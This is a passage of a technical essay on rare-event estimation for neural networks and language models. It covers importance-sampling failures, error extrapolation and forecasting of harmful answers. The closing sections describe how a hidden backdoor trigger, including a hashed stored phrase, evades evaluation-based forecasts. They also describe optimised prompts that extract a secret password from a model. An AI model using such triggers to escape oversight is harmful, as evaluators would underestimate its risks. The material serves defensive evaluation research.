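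The advice to include every dominating point came from earlier failures. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, studied samplers aimed only at the most likely way for an event to happen. In their examples, the variance shrinks more slowly than that of naive sampling, grows as the event gets rarer, or is infinite. Each event can happen in more than one way, and their remedy gives explicit weight to the less likely ones. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (2007) notes that such samplers can do much worse than direct Monte Carlo and uses mixtures to avoid the problem.

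Bai and colleagues reran one of these counterexamples, in which p is the probability that a sum of m independent terms ends up above 1.5m or below −1.5m. The second moment of the one-sided sampler tends to infinity as m grows, but with 10,000 samples its estimates were very close to those of the efficient alternative. At m = 50, the lower tail held about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of p, and none of ten million draws from the sampler fell in it. A proof of bad variance is therefore not enough to show that a sampler will fail in practice, because the region it neglects must also hold a noticeable share of p.

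Asymptotic efficiency only sometimes predicts performance. Bai and colleagues warn about this with the event that N is above 4 or below −4.04. A sampler centred on 4 reaches the lower interval about four times in 10¹⁶ draws, so it almost certainly misses that interval and gives an estimate 46% too low. The sampler is still strongly probabilistically efficient, because the lower interval becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. But the underestimate falls to 5% only when the event's probability p is around 10⁻⁶⁶.

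They also tested a random walk that may cross the level in either direction. The sampler aimed at the upper crossing gave 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ with a 95% interval of ±0.6 × 10⁻⁸, while the full mixture gave 19.3 × 10⁻⁸ ± 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The first estimate was too low by about a factor of two, even though its interval was narrower. The sampler that produced it still meets the criterion of weak probabilistic efficiency, which Bai and colleagues defend on the grounds that the order of magnitude is often what matters. That defence is reasonable for a factor of two, but the criterion sets no minimum share of the probability that a sampler must capture. With 10,000 separate regions at the same distance, a sampler aimed at one of them would also pass, and its estimate would be 10,000 times too low.

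### Ten thousand regions slightly farther away

The strong version can also fail badly if many regions lie only slightly farther away than the nearest one. For example, suppose there are 10,001 independent standard normal inputs, and the event occurs if the first exceeds 5 or any of the others exceeds 6. The event is then the union of one half-space at distance 5 from the origin and 10,000 at distance 6, all at right angles to one another. A ReLU network can represent this event exactly.

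The near region has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Each far region has probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, but together they come to 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 34 times as much as the near one. As the noise shrinks, the balance changes:

| Noise σ | p | Share of p in the near region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% |
| 0.78 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 99.8% |

The near region alone determines the limit, so a sampler centred on it is strongly probabilistically efficient. At σ = 1, however, 10,000 runs typically give an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 35 times too low. About one experiment in ten includes a draw from a far region, but that draw usually has so little weight that it changes the estimate by only about 0.1%.

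Here the classical criterion correctly rules out this sampler, because each far region is 6 away from the mirror image of the near point and efficiency requires a distance of 10. An equal mixture over all 10,001 dominating points is asymptotically efficient and needs about 6,000 runs for a 10% relative error, compared with nearly ten million for naive sampling. But finding 10,000 points at the pace of the search on the digit classifier would take about two years.

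Going from 1 to 41 points, as in the classifier experiment, would not reveal the problem. The estimate would rise by only 14%, and a developer could easily conclude that the remaining points don't matter. Ten million naive samples would reveal the error, because about 100 of them would be hits. But if every region were one unit farther away, p would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and ten million naive samples would probably contain no hits, even though the far regions would still hold 13 times as much probability as the near one.

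Bai and colleagues propose a stopping rule for rising thresholds that has the same problem. It ends the search when the next point's squared distance is more than C times the last one's, and any C above 1 gives the same asymptotic guarantee. In this example the squared distance jumps from 25 to 36, a factor of 1.44. With C = 1.5 the search finds all 10,001 points, but with C = 1.4 it stops after the first. If every threshold were half a unit higher, the search with C = 1.4 would also find them all. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that people often need to solve a problem at only one value of the rarity parameter, and that the choice of C then affects the accuracy.

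Which sampler is better also depends on the number of runs. With 10,000 runs at σ = 1, naive sampling returns zero about 90% of the time, so the sampler aimed at the near region is arguably more useful, even though its estimate is 35 times too low. With ten million runs, naive sampling is accurate to about 10%, while the other sampler is typically still 20 to 30 times too low. Choi and Glynn describe this pattern for an event with two tails. As the number of runs grows, the accuracy of a one-sided sampler improves, levels off until draws begin to reach the other tail, then improves again. Naive sampling reaches that tail sooner and overtakes the one-sided sampler. They conclude that which estimator is better depends on the available computation and the required accuracy, as well as on variance.

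### An efficient sampler that returns zero

Meeting the classical criterion doesn't guarantee good performance either. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, study the event that all d Gaussian inputs exceed a threshold. A sampler centred on the corner of this event is asymptotically efficient for any fixed d. But E[Z²]/p² grows like the rarity parameter raised to the power d/2, so with many inputs it can be very large even where practitioners would expect the method to work.

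With their formula, we can hold p at 10⁻⁸ and change only the number of inputs. E[Z²]/p² is about 7 with one input, 8,000 with ten, as in the earlier example of this kind, and 1.6 million with twenty. With twenty inputs, each has to exceed only 0.26. The sampler centres every input on that value, so each one exceeds it half the time, and all twenty do so in about one draw in a million. An experiment with 10,000 draws would therefore give an estimate of zero 99% of the time, even though the sampler misses no region and meets the classical criterion.

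This effect of high dimension depends on how sharply the event narrows towards its nearest point. If the event is a single half-space, the other inputs are irrelevant and the estimate needs the same number of samples as in one dimension. The limit is the same for a sharp corner as for a flat face.

### Reading a verdict at one noise level

The cases in which a single point served as the centre of the sampler can be set side by side:

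| Event and centre of the sampler | p | Asymptotic efficiency | Strong probabilistic efficiency | Result with 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier at σ = 0.2, nearest failing image | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails | Passes | Close to p, but intervals too narrow |
| N > 5 or N < −10, centred on 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Fails | Passes | Usually within 5% |
| N > 4 or N < −4.04, centred on 4 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails | Passes | 46% too low |
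| One near region and 10,000 farther ones, centred on the near one | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails | Passes | 35 times too low |
| Twenty inputs all above 0.26, centred on the corner | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Passes | Passes | Usually zero |

The first four rows have the same verdicts but very different results, so a developer cannot use either criterion to determine which of these situations a network is in. A developer who knows the terms of the inequality behind probabilistic efficiency can use it to distinguish them. The share p₂/p that the sampler neglects is negligible in the second row, 46% in the third and 97% in the fourth.

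Knowing whether a sampler passes an asymptotic efficiency criterion can still help a developer decide what to check. If it fails the classical criterion, some part of the event has weights large enough to dominate the variance, and for Gaussian noise the developer can use the distance from −a to find that part. The developer can then try to bound its probability at the actual noise level. If a mixture passes because it includes a complete list of dominating points, it leaves out no region. The number of runs needed is still uncertain and depends on the shape of the event near those points.

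For the digit classifier, the region beyond the nearest point's plane held about 80% of p, so aiming samples there was fairly safe. Bai and colleagues established this share by comparing their estimates with ten billion naive runs, because the theorem doesn't give it. They tested one image on a network with 40 hidden neurons, which is too little evidence to say how often larger networks have thousands of slightly more distant failure regions that together contribute more to p than the nearest one.

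## Whether scores at measurable probabilities carry over to rarer events

Researchers can score an estimator only on events whose probability they already know, and the failures that worry developers may be much rarer than those events. For the small transformers, computing reference probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹ took 4.3 billion prompts per distribution. For harmful answers from larger models, the check by Angell and colleagues stops near 10⁻⁴. A developer who cares about an event with probability 10⁻¹⁵ has to assume that the estimator's error changes predictably as events get rarer. An explicit error bound could justify that assumption, but none of the bounds described so far covers a trained transformer.

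### Errors within the measurable range

The test tokens span four orders of magnitude, so the existing results already show whether scores carry over from common tokens to rarer ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* groups the tokens by their number of hits among the 4.3 billion prompts. With the hits converted to probabilities, the average symmetric losses are:

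| Measured probability | QLD, 1 layer | GA-AMLS, 1 layer | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | QLD, 4 layers | GA-AMLS, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 14 | 13 | 15 | 89 | 10 | 31 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 | 21 | 36 | 28 | 33 | 20 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 | 16 | 51 | 21 | 45 | 12 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 96 | 19 | 76 | 17 | 72 | 16 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 139 | 18 | 108 | 18 | 95 | 19 |

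A developer who could measure only probabilities above 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ would choose QLD for the 2-layer and 4-layer models. GA-AMLS has the lower loss in every rarer group, so on this measure the ranking does not hold even for probabilities one order of magnitude smaller.

QLD's loss grows as tokens get rarer because it overestimates the probabilities of rare tokens more than those of common ones. On the 1-layer model, its loss for the most common group equals that of an estimator that is wrong by a factor of 83 on every token. For the rarest group, the factor is about 5,100.

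GA-AMLS's loss stays low for rare tokens partly because the penalty for an estimate of zero shrinks with p. In the most common group, that penalty is between about 700 and 3,400, so a small share of estimates near zero could account for the loss of 89 on the 2-layer model. In the rarest group, the penalty is only between about 33 and 69, so an estimator that always returned zero would beat QLD there, although GA-AMLS would still beat both.

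Other evidence suggests GA-AMLS's advantage is real. Over all tokens, it beat QLD at all three model sizes on squared error of the logarithm, a measure with no such ceiling. It also did better than QLD when Parulekar and Liu dropped tokens with fewer than 50 hits and gave more weight to the rarer remaining tokens.

The two importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, return zero most often for the rarest tokens, because a search with a fixed budget is less likely to find a triggering prompt when fewer exist. The better sampler depends on model size, so scores can fail to carry over to a larger model as well as to a rarer event.

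Some design choices carry over. The heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, which Parulekar and Liu chose for GA-AMLS using more common tokens, also did better than a normal distribution on the rare hexadecimal tokens. The exact shape of the tail still matters, and a setting called the degrees of freedom controls it. Of the 12 hexadecimal targets they checked, the number with estimates at least 1,000 times too low was zero with three degrees of freedom, one with the default of five, and six with ten. Far out in the tail, moving ten times farther from the center cuts the probability by a factor of 1,000 with three degrees of freedom and 100,000 with five. A small error in the assumed shape can therefore matter much more at 10⁻¹⁵ than at 10⁻⁹.

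### Measuring the trend as a slope

One way to put a number on such trends is a simple empirical counterpart of the asymptotic criteria. It is an illustrative construction, not an established method:

1. Group tokens with known probabilities by how rare they are.
2. In each group, calculate the relative error (p̂ − p)/p of every estimate, then take the root mean square.
3. Plot the logarithm of this error against log(1/p), fit a straight line and read off its slope b.

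The error then grows like (1/p)ᵇ. Naive sampling has a slope of 1/2 because its relative error is about 1/√p for a single run. Averaging a fixed number of runs lowers the line without changing its slope. A slope of 0 could indicate either bounded relative error or logarithmic efficiency, since growth slower than any power of 1/p looks almost flat over a few orders of magnitude. In the Gaussian example, the sampler N(γ, 1) has a relative error of 2.1 at γ = 4 and 2.6 at γ = 6. Its slope between those points is only 0.02, although it does not have bounded relative error.

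A flat line is good only if the error is also small. An estimator that always returns zero produces a flat line, because its relative error is 100% at every probability. A developer could therefore miss an estimator's collapse to zero on this plot, and would also need to plot the share of estimates that are far too low.

QLD's estimates are mostly too high. Its losses in the table for the most common and rarest groups give a rough slope between 0.5 and 0.6 on all three models. QLD's error therefore grows at least as fast as that of naive sampling, although it starts from a very different level. If the trend on the 1-layer model continued to 10⁻¹⁵, QLD's estimates there would be about 30 million times too high.

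The reference values are also a problem, because they come from naive sampling and have a slope of 1/2 themselves. A perfect estimator would appear to have the same slope, so a developer might conclude that it was no better than naive sampling. Dropping tokens with fewer than 50 hits limits this noise but shortens the measurable range to just under three orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating to 10⁻¹⁵

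Suppose a developer has exact reference values and measures these invented errors:

| p | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 10% | 15% | 13% | 22% | 20% |

The fitted slope is 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.16. At a slope of 0.08, the error only doubles while p falls by a factor of 10,000, which looks excellent. Extending the line to 10⁻¹⁵ gives a relative error of 63%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 280%. An error of 14% would be very good, but with an error of 280% the estimator could not be relied on even for the order of magnitude. If the developer leaves out the 10⁻⁹ group, the interval widens to between 4% and 2,500%.

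These intervals assume that the line stays straight. It would bend if, for example, the relative variance were 0.04 + 10⁻¹²/p, which might happen if the sampler could reach a tiny share of each event only through ordinary random draws. The relative error would be 20.0% at 10⁻⁵ and 20.2% at 10⁻⁹, so the measured slope would be practically zero, because the second term is too small to notice in that range. At 10⁻¹⁵, the relative error would be about 3,200% and the slope 1/2.

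### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, offers a more principled way to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict failures in a large deployment from a small evaluation. Their index is the number of queries n, which is a more natural choice for a language model than most rarity parameters because the number of queries grows during a deployment while the model and the query distribution can stay the same.

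Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, a developer can estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000) directly but must extrapolate to Q(100,000).

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q). Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. The researchers assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line in the tail. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

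Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor. For example, if Q(100) is 10⁻¹² and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁹, then −log₁₀ Q(n) has shrunk from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n give 6.75 and 5.06, so the forecast for Q(100,000) is about 9 × 10⁻⁶.

The researchers tested this on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used two Claude models and the corresponding base models, and measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones.

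The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fits a single distribution to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Larger evaluations reduced the error. With 1,000 queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders for every deployment size and did not clearly increase as the deployment grew.

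Another of their tests is closer to estimating p for a fixed model. They forecast the share of queries that give a key word in the harmful answer a probability above some threshold, such as 50%, when such queries are too rare to expect even one in the evaluation. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six. The simpler method was off by three to four orders of magnitude.

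These results are good evidence that some trends continue for two or three orders of magnitude, the limit of the tests. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the longest test by Jones and colleagues, although they suggest that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. They did not test what happens when deployment queries differ from evaluation queries.

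They noticed that their forecasts tend to be too high, and that the error grows for longer forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show that fitting a line to the ten highest scores produces this bias even if the true tail is perfectly straight. When the deployment is 100 times larger than the evaluation, the average bias has the same effect as assuming 4.6 times too many queries. The factor is 9.6 for a deployment 1,000 times larger, and their formula gives about 86 for one a million times larger. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but this bias does not protect against a change in the tail's shape.

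The tail often isn't straight. The Gumbel type includes distributions, such as the normal, whose tails approach the required line very slowly or not at all. Schwarzer and Niekum also examined four scores on real chatbot conversations, including response length and toxicity, and found that the tails differed greatly between scores and between evaluation sizes. A forecast that works for one score may therefore fail for another.

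### A hidden trigger

Any trend can break if something rare and unrelated to it lies beyond the measured range. Suppose each response has a severity score, and the probability of exceeding a severity of s is 10⁻ˢ. Now add a hidden trigger, a particular four-token phrase at the end of the prompt that always produces the most severe response. If each token is one of 1,000 equally likely ones, this phrase has probability 10⁻¹², and

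P(severity > s) ≈ 10⁻ˢ + 10⁻¹².

At s = 9, the trigger raises the probability by only 0.1%. Detecting this excess by naive sampling would take about four quadrillion runs, so the measurable probabilities appear to lie on a straight line. Extrapolating the line to s = 15 gives 10⁻¹⁵, but the true probability is about 1,000 times higher.

The 4.3 billion prompts behind the reference values have about a 0.4% chance of including the trigger. If none of them includes it, the results are the same as for a model without the trigger, and any method that uses only those results must make the same forecast for both models. An estimator's measured slope doesn't help either, because an estimator that ignores the trigger has an error of only 0.1% at a probability of 10⁻⁹ but misses 99.9% of the probability at s = 15.

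Schwarzer and Niekum analyse the general case. If a fraction ε of inputs belongs to a separate, dangerous group, the chance that m test inputs miss the group while N deployment inputs include it is about

e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε)).

This chance is close to 1 when mε is far below 1 and Nε is well above 1. For the four-token phrase, it is over 99% with a test of 4.3 billion prompts and a deployment of ten trillion.

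They showed the problem in a small language model with a secret password in its instructions. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few were attacks optimised by computer. In one illustrative run, the fitted line gave the worst prompt about a 35% probability of making the model reveal the password, but the actual probability was 93%. To fix this, they fine-tune the model until its failures follow the line more closely. In the main password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. However, fine-tuning produces a different model, and the training has to include examples of the dangerous group.

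A similar break can occur on the path that Pernice and Aranguri use between two models. If one kind of compliant response dominates at the blends they measure and another dominates in the original model, the fitted line describes the first kind, not the second.

### When search fails but the probability is easy to estimate

Extrapolation can also be reliable far beyond the measurable range, as in the Alignment Research Center's example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. If the 256-bit hash behaves like a random string, the probability that it begins with k zeros is 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ for k = 29 and 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ for k = 50.

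No known practical search is much better than trying inputs at random, so finding one hit at k = 50 takes about 10¹⁵ attempts. The formula needs no hits, and a developer can check it by brute force for every k up to about 29.

The formula is credible at k = 50 because it is based on how the output is produced, and the measurements only confirm it. The designers of SHA-256 intended every bit to look random, and the 50th bit is no different from the 29th in this respect. There is no comparable explanation for a straight line fitted to an estimator's error on a trained network.

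Even this reasoning fails if somebody has planted a trigger. Suppose a model hashes the last four tokens of every prompt and misbehaves if the result equals a stored value. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of misbehavior of about 10⁻⁷⁷. But if whoever planted the trigger chose the stored value by hashing a real phrase, the true probability is 10⁻¹², as before.

An analyst who found this comparison in the weights could hash all 10¹² possible phrases, which takes far less computation than running the whole model on each one. A 12-token phrase would have 10³⁶ possibilities, too many to check. Random prompts would almost never contain the phrase, but anyone who knew it could type it in.
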